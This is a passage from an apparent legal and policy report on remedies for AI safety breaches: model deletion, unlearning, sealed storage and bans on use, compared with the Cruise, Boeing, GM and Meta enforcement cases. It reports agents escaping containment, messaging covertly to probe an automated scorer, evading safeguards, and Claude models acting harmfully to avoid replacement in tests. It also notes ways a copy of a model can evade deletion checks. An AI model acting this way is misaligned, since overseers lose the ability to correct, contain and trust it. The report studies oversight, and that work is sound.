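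These methods help much less when the problem is what a model can do. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a developer can remove a scientific paper from the training data, but not a general idea such as how to make a toxic molecule, which the model may have pieced together from many harmless sources. An enforcer would then usually have to choose between suppressing the ability with safeguards and deleting the whole model.

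### When a safety breach would justify deletion

In the Everalbum and WW cases, the models to be destroyed were products of the violation. Most breaches of an AI safety law have no such connection to the model. A developer can train a model lawfully and then report an incident late, publish a misleading statement or ignore its own safety framework. A developer's filing record also does not show whether its model is dangerous.

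A purely causal test would be a poor guide to when a model should be deleted. New York, for example, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. If a developer trained a model without filing one, the model would in a sense be the product of a violation, but destroying it over missing paperwork would be absurd.

A developer that skips a promised safety test usually gains time. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite a 1990 trade-secrets case, Integrated Cash Management v. Digital Transactions, in which the court approved an injunction to cancel the head start a company had gained by misusing secrets. A judge could treat a premature release the same way. Taking away the money earned by releasing early, or keeping the model off the market long enough to cancel the advantage, would fit the breach much better than destroying a model the developer was entitled to build.

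The better justification for deleting a model in a safety case is the danger it still poses. A California judge could probably consider deletion under the Unfair Competition Law or the nuisance statute, but the state would have to explain why no milder remedy would work. SB 1047's summer draft similarly allowed deletion only after harm or when there was an imminent threat.

That would be difficult to show for the prototype in the July attack. OpenAI had already locked it away, so the state would need evidence that someone might steal it or that OpenAI might bring it back without adequate precautions. If another model would have escaped under the same test conditions, deleting this one would leave the main cause in place, whereas an order about testing would address it.

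The case for deletion would be stronger if a model repeatedly evaded its safeguards, could help someone kill large numbers of people, and had few uses that a safer model could not serve. But many dangerous abilities are also useful, as Mythos 5's were to the organizations that used it for defense. A judge deciding whether to order deletion would have to weigh the loss of that protection as well as the developer's loss.

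### Deletion for a late report

If a model cost $1 billion to train, deleting it over a late incident report would destroy an investment a thousand times SB 53's maximum penalty, not counting lost sales. The delay might not have affected anyone's safety. It would be hard to persuade a judge that a legislature that set such a low maximum also expected the developer to lose the model.

Supporters of deletion could answer that a severe threat deters developers even if courts rarely carry it out. In the earlier example, a new model brought in an extra $2.5 billion a year. If deletion cost the developer one year of those sales, a 2 percent chance of it would be an expected loss of $50 million, more than the $48 million gained from an early release.

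But judges who think deletion excessive will refuse to order it, and a developer's lawyers will know this. The threat of deletion could also reduce reporting. A developer that has missed the 15-day deadline should still have a reason to report on day 16. If a late report could lead to the model's deletion, the developer would have a strong reason to say nothing and hope that nobody found out.

Suppose a developer learned that its model could escape every safeguard it had, deliberately hid this from the state and kept selling access. The concealment would justify a much heavier penalty than a missed deadline would, and it would give a judge good reason to distrust the developer's promises to keep the model under control. Deletion might then be proportionate because the danger would continue and the model would lack a trustworthy owner. The missing report would be evidence of both, not the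 reason for deletion.

Deleting a model immediately could hinder an investigation. Experts may need to run the model to learn how it got past its safeguards, and a court may need it to decide who was responsible. The FTC's order against Everalbum let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, including evidence for pending lawsuits. Everalbum had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then confirm the deletion within 30 days after the duty to preserve it ended. A similar order against a frontier developer could leave the weights in existence for years, and someone would have to keep them secure until the case was over.

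## Whether deletion removes the danger

If a court ordered OpenAI to delete the internal prototype from the July attack, an engineer could erase the main file in minutes. Whether that ended the danger would depend on what other copies existed and how hard the model would be to rebuild.

### What has to go

A training run can last months, so developers save the weights at intervals, as checkpoints, in case the hardware fails. A checkpoint from late in the run can do nearly everything the finished model can. A deletion order therefore has to cover checkpoints as well as the final weights. It also has to cover backups and any copies on researchers' machines, in cloud companies' data centers, or with customers who run the model themselves.

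A deletion order can fail if a single copy of the model is missed, and copies are easy to miss. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as having a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Derivative models are harder to define. Frontier developers routinely train smaller, cheaper versions of their own models on the larger models' outputs, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Product names also don't reliably identify the underlying model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so a company that deleted only "Fable 5" could have kept everything that worried the government.

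A developer may also use one model to write training material for the next. An order against every model trained on the deleted model's outputs might then cover every later model the company made. A narrower order could cover only derivatives that keep the dangerous ability, but someone would have to test each derivative for it.

### What survives

Even a search that found every copy of the model would leave the developer with its training code, data, research results and staff. The FTC's deletion orders covered data because the companies had obtained it wrongly, but after a safety breach the developer would usually have a right to keep its data.

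Deleting a model leaves the developer with its research, which may be worth more than the training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs also took a minority of the research computing budget at two Chinese developers, about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. These estimates cover three companies and have wide margins of error, but in all three most of the money bought knowledge that would survive the loss of a model.

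### The cost of building it again

A developer that started again the day after deletion would have to pay for the final run a second time. If it waited, the run would probably cost less, because better methods and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If the original run cost C and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, rebuilding after t years costs

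C / r^t

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for r, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. An older estimate, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the requirement halved every 8.4 months. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only the cheapest models to reach each level of ability. The table illustrates these rates for a model that cost $500 million to train.

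| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost after six months | Cost after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | $354 million | $250 million |
| 2.7 times (halving every 8.4 months) | $305 million | $186 million |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | $158 million | $50 million |
| 50 times (high end of Epoch AI's range) | $71 million | $10 million |
| 60 times (MIRI) | $65 million | $8 million |

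Computing power also gets cheaper. At the 1.3-fold yearly improvement given in *Efficiency vs Capability*, the best guess for the cost after a year would fall from $50 million to about $38 million.

The rates are uncertain. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used and models can improve on benchmarks without improving as much at real work. Much of the saving may come from better training data, some of it written by stronger models. A developer under a deletion order might have to rebuild without the deleted model's outputs, which would be more expensive than the table's figures.

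Rebuilding also takes time, and for a popular model the lost sales could exceed the cost of computing. At the sales assumed in the earlier example, three months of retraining would cost the developer about $625 million in lost sales, more than the original training run cost. But a three-month ban on using the model would cost the developer the same sales without destroying anything.

A court that wanted more than a delay would have to forbid the developer from building an equivalent model. It would then have to define "equivalent", which is as hard as defining a "more capable" model in the nonprofits' lawsuit.

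### Copies and imitations in other hands

An order against a developer does little about models that other people hold, because American courts generally cannot bind someone who was not a party to the case. Wilf-Townsend (2025) writes in *The Deletion Remedy* that an order for Meta to delete LLaMA would not affect the millions of copies that other people have, or the software that tens of thousands of developers have built with it.

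Wilf-Townsend sees arguments for and against a judge ordering deletion when a model has already spread too widely for anyone to remove it. The order might do the plaintiff little good, but refusing it could reward the company for spreading the model so widely. He suggests that damages may sometimes be the better remedy. However, damages would not reduce the danger from a model that could help someone make a weapon.

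People can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, through distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If Anthropic later had to delete those models, the three companies would still have any exchanges they had collected.

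Such imitation has limits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 model with smaller models that DeepSeek used it to train. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science. An imitation that used nearly as many parameters at a time scored 62.1 percent, and the smallest scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI's rough conclusion is that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold, but that imitations may do well on the tests they trained for and less well elsewhere.

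Competitors may catch up even without copying. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap between the best closed models and the best published ones at four months. The gap can be longer for a particular ability, and was about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

A few months can still be valuable. If a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, software companies can use the time to fix the flaws it would have exploited. Deletion also works better before release, when outsiders have neither the weights nor a large collection of outputs. OpenAI's prototype had no customers who could have imitated it, whereas Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the government intervened.

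### Proving that a copy is gone

An inspector cannot confirm that no copy of a model exists anywhere. Enforcers have therefore relied on sworn statements, as in the FTC's cases, backed by the threat of contempt for false ones. But a statement is only as accurate as the company's own inventory, and an honest executive may not know about a copy that an engineer made a year earlier.

A log of copies would help if the developer had kept it from the start. It could record each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents and used to identify it. An auditor could then search storage systems and backups for matching hashes. But changing a single parameter produces a different hash, so someone could disguise a copy with a trivial edit.

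The developer could also falsify the log. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), whose method records hashes throughout the training of language models, warns that the hashes don't protect against a malicious operator who controls both the file and its recorded hash. It suggests authenticated logs or confirmation by an outside party. If an enforcer received each hash when the developer created the file, the developer could not alter the log later without detection, though it could still fail to register a copy.

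Researchers have designed deletion certificates, but their scope is narrower. The certificate in *Missing-by-Design* (2026) lists the parameters a developer changed to remove one type of input, such as audio, and includes a hash of the resulting model. An outsider can check that the released file matches the certificate, but not whether the old file still exists. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026) certifies removal from a separate memory and expressly excludes deletion from a model's weights.

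If data centers kept reliable records of what their chips did, an auditor might notice that a supposedly deleted model was still running, though not that a copy was in storage. Running a large model for many customers takes a lot of specialized chips, and training a replacement takes more. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads, tamper-resistant hardware and verifiable audits among the unsolved problems, and calls many of the proposed tools "hypothetical and speculative". It also lists proof of learning, or evidence that a particular training run produced a particular model, which would help an auditor tell a new model from a disguised old one.

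Such monitoring is likely to become less useful over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as training needs less computing power, people will be able to build dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. For now, the best check available is probably an audit of storage, access logs and cloud accounts, combined with interviews of the engineers who handled the model. It could find copies kept through carelessness, but a determined person could still hide one on a portable drive.

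### Removing only the dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning is meant to remove selected knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. If it worked reliably, a court could order a developer to remove a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens without destroying its ability to translate or write software.

The surest method is to remove the unwanted material from the training data and train again from scratch, which researchers call the "gold standard". This costs as much as a new model. *Unlearning at Scale* describes a more exact version, in which the developer logs the training run in enough detail to replay it without the unwanted text. Both this method and dividing the data among many smaller models require preparation before training starts.

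Some methods that need less computation alter the finished weights. One estimates how much the unwanted examples influenced each parameter and then reverses that influence. According to Achille and colleagues, these estimates become unreliable in very large networks because training is too complex. Other methods train the model a little further so that it refuses questions on the forbidden subject or answers them badly. Still others leave the weights alone and filter what users see.

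Filters and refusals suppress an answer but may leave the knowledge behind it in the model. Removing that knowledge does not guarantee safe answers either. As Bogen and colleagues explained earlier, a model trained without hacking manuals might still work out an attack from its general knowledge of programming.

In tests, knowledge removed from models has tended to return. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used unlearning methods to try to remove a set of facts from language models. They then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the retraining. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the supposedly removed facts must still have been in the weights.

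Filtering the data before training has worked better than unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models without material on biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than models that had learned it and then been put through unlearning. But they could still use the information when someone supplied it in a question. The models were small, and the result supports training a replacement more than repairing the original.

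An enforcer would also struggle to tell whether unlearning had worked. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) finds that testing the outputs of a model trained in the usual way cannot prove that data are gone, because an edited model can pass every output test while its earlier layers retain the information. The paper offers a design that makes forgetting provable, but the fully provable version gets fewer than half the answers right on a simple image-recognition test, and the researchers did not try the design on language models.

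Unlearning scores can be unstable. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026) audited 263 released models and found that a harmless recalibration changed some published results, even though no removed data had come back. Two expert witnesses could therefore test the same model and give a judge different numbers.

Unlearning may still be useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because users cannot easily retrain it, though someone who stole the weights could. Wilf-Townsend expects that judges will have to accept imperfect compliance with all the milder technical remedies, and notes that a judge may sometimes prefer deletion simply because it is easier to administer. That advantage is smaller if nobody can verify the deletion.

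### Reasons to keep the weights

The July attack shows how much investigators can learn after the first account of an incident. Early reports described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board. Perez quotes their finding that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

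Message logs can support much of that work without the model. But testing whether the agents would do the same thing again, or whether a new safeguard would stop them, requires the weights.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) to preserve the weights of every model it releases, and every model it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still repeated the promise in August 2026.

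Anthropic gave several reasons for preserving old models. Researchers can learn from them, and some users value them. More speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic also reported that in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse. A developer carrying out a deletion order would therefore be wise to disconnect a capable agent from its tools first.

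Anthropic's voluntary promise to keep old model weights would not excuse it from obeying a court order to delete them. Its reasons for the promise could still matter, because courts consider the public interest when deciding whether to grant an injunction, and Wilf-Townsend gives a model's scientific or medical value as an example. Enforcers also know from the promise that the old weights exist, which makes it harder for the company to say later that it lost track of them.

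Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for someone else to take custody of them if the company fails. A court could use the same arrangement to take a dangerous model away from its developer without destroying it.

### Sealed storage and a ban on use

In sealed storage, the developer would encrypt one copy of the weights and delete the others. The court could divide the key among the developer, an independent custodian and a government laboratory, so that none of them could decrypt the copy alone. OpenAI encrypted its prototype, but nobody has reported that an outsider holds part of the key. Reuel and colleagues list shared control of models as an open problem, so a court would be relying on an arrangement that has had little use in practice.

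A simple ban on use would leave the weights with the developer. Such a ban is the easiest order to write and to reverse, but it is hard to police inside a company, where a few researchers could run the model without customers noticing.

| Remedy | How the model could return | Evidence that remains | What an enforcer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A hidden copy or a new training run | Logs and test records | Sworn statements and storage audits |
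| Sealed storage | Misuse or theft of the key, a hidden copy or a new training run | The weights, logs and test records | The sealed file against a registered hash; storage audits for other copies |
| Ban on use | The developer restarts it, or someone steals it | The weights, logs and test records | Usage and hardware records |
| Unlearning | Further training restores the ability | The original only if someone keeps it | Tests, which can miss hidden knowledge |

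Lee and colleagues, writing about copyright, observe that destroying a model adds little to a permanent injunction except that it can't be undone. A stored model could become lawful to use if its developer later bought a license. In a safety case, the developer may similarly find a better safeguard, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in under three weeks.

Permanently deleting a model's weights helps most against a thief who could use them but could not train such a model. It helps less against the original developer, which has the code and staff to train another. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, that developer could rebuild the $500 million model after a year for a tenth of the price, so deleting the old weights would do little to restrain it without a continuing ban on building another.

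A judge could order the developer to seal the model immediately, let both sides' experts test it under supervision, and decide on deletion after the trial. If the custodian could not keep the weights safe until then, the judge might have to order deletion sooner and accept the loss of evidence.

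## Fines and stop orders in car, aircraft and workplace safety

Enforcers have little experience of halting or deleting frontier models, but regulators of cars, aircraft and workplaces have fined companies and stopped their operations for decades. In two of the best-documented cases, Cruise and Boeing each faced both remedies for much the same conduct, so the remedies can be compared.

### Cruise's robotaxis

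On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise left the dragging out of its accounts to regulators. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met with the company the next day and saw a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and got the full footage ten days later, according to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023). Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, also omitted the dragging. Although Cruise employees gave NHTSA the full video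 that day, the company never corrected the report, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers without a driver and to test driverless cars. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took effect at once and would last until Cruise satisfied the department, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Police could impound any car still operating under the suspended testing permit, and requesting a hearing would not pause the testing suspension. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

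The fines came the following year. Cruise had offered to pay the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000 for withholding information. In the commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), the judge asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the information. Cruise eventually paid that amount, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum allowed. It also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and federal prosecutors $500,000.

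The three fines totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise's adjusted loss for 2023 was $2.7 billion, according to GM (2025), so it was losing that much about every seven hours. Cruise paid the injured woman far more than it paid in fines, $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

The suspension had a much more visible effect. Although California's order applied only within the state, Cruise halted its driverless service across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. It cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its staff, according to BNN Bloomberg, and parted with almost all its executives. The robotaxi service had not returned when GM stopped funding it in December 2024.

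The suspension was probably one of several reasons the business failed. Cruise had lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash, according to Fortune (2023). GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and a more competitive market when it announced its decision. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, points out that Ford and Volkswagen had also abandoned large investments in robotaxis. The crash would also have damaged public trust without any action by the DMV.

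GM's accounts don't show whether the suspension caused its retreat. They record $1.6 billion in restructuring charges for Cruise over 2023 and 2024, but these also cover the delay of a new vehicle and the merger of Cruise's engineers into GM. Most plausibly, the suspension sped up a retreat that GM might have made anyway. Cruise lost over a year to the suspension while its main rival, Waymo, kept expanding.

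Cruise's revenue in 2023 was $102 million, so the suspension hurt it more by delaying its growth than by taking away fares. A halt could hurt an unprofitable AI developer in the same way, by giving competitors time and investors a reason to doubt it. But a developer with OpenAI's revenue would also lose a lot of sales.

NHTSA's reporting rule also made Cruise's omission easy to prove, because it required a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. SB 53 requires much less detail, so a developer could report that an agent had escaped, leave out what it did next, and argue that the report was complete.

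### Boeing's groundings and production limit

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. US prosecutors charged Boeing with misleading the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about the plane.

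Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing put the total cost at $18.6 billion. FlightGlobal breaks this down into $8.3 billion in concessions to customers, $6.3 billion in higher production costs, and $4 billion for suspending production and slowly restarting it. Boeing had just reported its first annual loss since 1997, according to Fortune (2020).

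A year later Boeing settled the criminal charge for $2.5 billion. Most of that was compensation for airlines and the victims' families, and the criminal penalty was $243.6 million (Fortune, 2021). The estimated cost of the crisis was about 76 times the penalty.

That ratio overstates the effect of the order. After two crashes, Boeing would have had to redesign the software anyway, and many airlines and passengers would have refused to use the plane until it did. The $18.6 billion was also a forecast that assumed the grounding would end around mid-2020. Still, the grounding made Boeing's market access depend on the repair. The FAA let the MAX fly again only after Boeing had made MCAS less powerful and connected it to two sensors instead of one. The FAA also required airlines to make further repairs and retrain their pilots.

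The main failure of the FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was that it came too late. The agency did not ground the plane after the first crash, which killed 189 people, and the second killed 157. Officials had the power to act at once but did not yet think the evidence was strong enough. An AI regulator with an emergency power would still have to decide when the evidence was strong enough to use it.

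The grounding led Boeing to fix a design fault, but not the quality problems in its factories. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737-9 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA grounded similar planes for inspection and later that month barred Boeing from making more than 38 MAX jets a month. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3,139,319, the most the law allowed. The FAA (2025) had found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing and a supplier, and said Boeing had presented two unairworthy planes for certification. Boeing has since paid about $3.1 million, according to Flying.

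Boeing (2025) reported revenue of $15.2 billion for the last quarter of 2024. At that rate, it took in the amount of the fine in about 27 minutes, even though a strike had stopped much of its production that quarter. If a jet sells for $50 million, delaying the delivery of one jet holds up about 16 times the amount of the fine.

The 2025 fines were partly for interference with the independence of safety officials, which the FAA had alleged at Boeing before. In 2020 the agency proposed $1.25 million in penalties, alleging that managers in South Carolina had pressured Boeing employees who performed safety functions on its behalf (FAA, 2020). The two cases concerned different periods, and one repeat does not prove that the earlier fine had no effect, but it is no evidence that a fine of this size solves the problem.

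The production limit could cost Boeing far more than the fine, but its actual cost is easy to exaggerate. In its annual report for 2024, Boeing still only planned to reach the limit of 38 jets a month later in 2025, so for more than a year it was building too few planes for the limit to hold it back. Its own quality problems and the strike reduced output more.

The limit mattered more as Boeing recovered. The MAX was sold out until the end of the decade, so every increase in production brought in money sooner, and Boeing needed the FAA's agreement to make more than 38 a month. The agency raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025. By September 2026 Boeing was trying to stabilize production at 47 a month, but slow wing production was holding it back, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) report in *Boeing clears key regulatory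 hurdle* that a new assembly line still had to pass an FAA audit before it could start deliveries that November. Unlike a fine, which a company pays once, the limit gave Boeing a reason to satisfy inspectors each time it wanted to increase production.

In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the terms of its 2021 settlement of a criminal case, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and pay a second $243.6 million fine (Fortune, 2024). A judge rejected that deal. Under a new one in May 2025, Boeing avoided prosecution by agreeing to spend more than $1.1 billion, made up of the second fine, $444.5 million for victims' families and $445 million for safety, quality and compliance programs (American Machinist, 2025). Boeing had to spend more after breaking the first settlement, but it still avoided the conviction it had risked by doing so.

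### General Motors' ignition switch

GM's ignition-switch case shows what happens when an enforcer can fine a company but can't easily stop its product. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars could slip out of position while someone was driving, which cut the engine and could keep the airbags from inflating. Some GM employees had known of problems with the switch for about a decade before the company began recalling the cars in February 2014. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

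A carmaker has to tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. In a May 2014 consent order, GM agreed to pay $35 million for failing to do so, the highest penalty the law allowed for a related series of violations. NHTSA also charged it $7,000 a day until it handed over a report on its internal investigation. A full year at that rate would have cost about $2.6 million. The $35 million penalty equaled roughly two hours of GM's 2013 revenue, which was about $155 billion.

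The consent order also put GM under what the U.S. Department of Transportation called "unprecedented oversight requirements" (*General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty*). GM dismissed 15 employees and recalled about 30 million vehicles that year for many different defects. The fine was probably a minor reason for this, because the company also faced congressional hearings, lawsuits and a criminal investigation.

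The investigation ended in September 2015 with a $900 million settlement, almost 26 times the civil penalty. Federal prosecutors accused GM of hiding the defect from NHTSA and of wire fraud against consumers. They agreed to drop the charges if GM complied with the settlement for three years and accepted an independent monitor. The prosecutors could demand more than NHTSA because the cap on the agency's penalties did not apply to them. Congress raised that cap to $105 million three months after the settlement.

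General fraud laws could likewise yield larger penalties than a safety statute in an AI case, though they are a poor substitute when a developer was reckless but didn't deceive anyone.

GM's cars stayed on the road while owners waited for new switches. The company told owners to remove everything but the ignition key from their key rings, since extra weight made the fault more likely. In April 2014 a federal judge in Texas refused to make GM tell owners to stop driving, leaving the matter to NHTSA. American carmakers certify their own cars, so NHTSA had no certificate to suspend. Customers already owned about 2.6 million defective cars, and GM could offer repairs but could not force anyone to bring a car in.

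### Inspections and publicity in workplaces

Cruise, Boeing and GM drew unusual attention, and each faced several pressures at once. Workplace safety offers better evidence about cause and effect because researchers can compare thousands of workplaces.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied a program in which California's workplace safety agency randomly chose sites in dangerous industries for inspection. They matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. They found no measurable harm to employment, sales or business survival.

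Random selection makes this evidence much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, since agencies often inspect a workplace right after an accident, when injuries would probably fall anyway. But the study cannot separate the effects of the different parts of an inspection, because an inspector may point out a hazard the owner had missed, order a repair and impose a fine on the same visit. The study also measured the effect only on workplaces that were inspected, not on those that feared an inspection.

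Johnson (2020) addressed the second question in *Regulation by Shaming*. From 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000 or $45,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had similar records, but OSHA was much more likely to issue a press release about those above it. Johnson compared the two groups by what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers.

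Where OSHA had publicized a case, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at neighboring workplaces, and injuries fell too. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers worried about how their own workers would react.

This is the best support for the view that publicity can deter more than a modest fine, but it is unclear how well it applies to AI. Neighboring employers may first learn of a penalty from a local press release, whereas the few frontier developers already know about each other's failures. The attack on Hugging Face was worldwide news without an enforcer publicizing it. But AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor, so a developer may have even more reason than a factory owner to care what its staff think.

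Neither study tested stop orders, which some workplace inspectors can also issue. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order workers out of the affected area, and a California inspector can tag a dangerous machine to prohibit its use. But OSHA has to ask a federal court to order work stopped.

### What the stop orders relied on

The suspension of Cruise and the two Boeing groundings worked partly because the companies needed the government's permission to operate. A regulator can suspend a permit or certificate without proving in court that the company should stop, and the company then has to show that it is fit to return. The AI safety laws have no equivalent, because even the filing rules in New York and Illinois do not depend on safety.

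Cars and planes are also easy to identify. Each has a serial number and can be in only one place at a time, and most have a registered owner. Police could recognize a Cruise car and impound it. The developer of a hosted model can likewise take it out of use by cutting off access, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Published weights are harder to trace than GM's defective cars. GM knew how many cars it had sold, and state registers listed their owners, but nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded a model.

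Inspectors on site can find problems that a company would not report, but Boeing's case shows the risk of relying on them too much. The FAA had long let Boeing employees carry out some of its checks, and it documented hundreds of violations only after a panel fell off a plane. AI developers also rely on their own experts to decide whether a model is safe. The European Commission's right of access to models comes closest to an inspector's powers, while the American state laws provide for no government inspectors.

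With technical standards, an inspector knows what to look for and a company knows what to repair. An 1838 American law required inspectors to certify that steamboat boilers were safe but did not define "safe", so one inspector might pass a boat that another would fail. After more explosions, Congress specified boiler materials and pressure tests in 1852. By 1893, Perez notes, it also required railroads to fit continuous brakes so that engineers could control a train's speed. AI testing is closer to steamboat inspection under the 1838 law, because developers write their own frameworks and there is no accepted test for whether an environment can contain a capable agent.

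| What a stop order needs | Hosted model | Published weights | Unreleased internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A license or certificate to suspend | None based on safety | None, and suspending one would not disable existing copies | None based on safety |
| Units that officials can find | Yes, through the developer and its cloud providers | No | Yes, but usually only with the developer's records |
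| Inspectors with access | In the EU, on demand; none under the state laws | Anyone can test the model, but nobody can inspect every user | The EU's powers are in dispute; none under the state laws |
| Technical standards | Few | Few | Fewest, especially for containing agents |

Hosted models are therefore the closest match to robotaxis and jets, but they lose their value much faster. Boeing could still sell the MAX after a 20-month grounding, while most customers would have left a frontier model by then. A long halt would punish an AI developer more heavily, so officials might be reluctant to impose one.

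Unreleased models are harder to compare with aircraft, since regulators usually stop aircraft from flying or from reaching customers. Cruise is a closer parallel, because California suspended its driverless testing permit as well as its passenger permit. The crash happened under the passenger permit, but the DMV reasoned that the test cars might behave the same way. It still allowed the safer option of testing with a human driver.

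An order like that would have suited OpenAI's July test. But OpenAI tested its agents on its own computers, and outsiders noticed only after the agents had broken into someone else's. Cruise's tests took place on public streets, where a pedestrian, the police and another agency could all see what went wrong.

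## Fines and orders in data protection and platform law

Social networks and online marketplaces resemble frontier developers more closely than carmakers do, because they run their software on their own servers, serve many countries at once and can change their products overnight. Some are also rich enough to pay a billion-dollar fine. In most of the cases below, the regulator combined a fine with an order, and the order was often the greater threat to the company.

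### Meta's penalties in the United States and Europe

In July 2019 Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion for mishandling users' data, including data that reached Cambridge Analytica. That was about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The FTC could demand a civil penalty only because Facebook had broken an order it had accepted in 2012.

Facebook's share price rose by almost 2 percent on the day news of the settlement broke, adding about $10 billion to the company's value, twice the penalty. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the price already reflected most of it, and the settlement removed the risk of something worse. The rise therefore does not show that investors thought $5 billion was trivial.

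The settlement also included a 20-year conduct order. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of each new product and accept an outside assessor. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally. Meta said in early 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program since 2019. It would have spent some of that anyway because of European law, but the order probably changed the company's daily work more than the fine did.

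It is less clear whether users are better protected. Rohit Chopra, who later welcomed the order against Everalbum, voted against the Facebook settlement because it left the company's financial incentives in place. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the Facebook order and proposed to bar it from profiting from minors' data. Meta disputed the accusation.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1.1 percent of its 2022 revenue, for sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States without enough protection from American surveillance. That was still the largest GDPR fine in August 2026, according to *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026).

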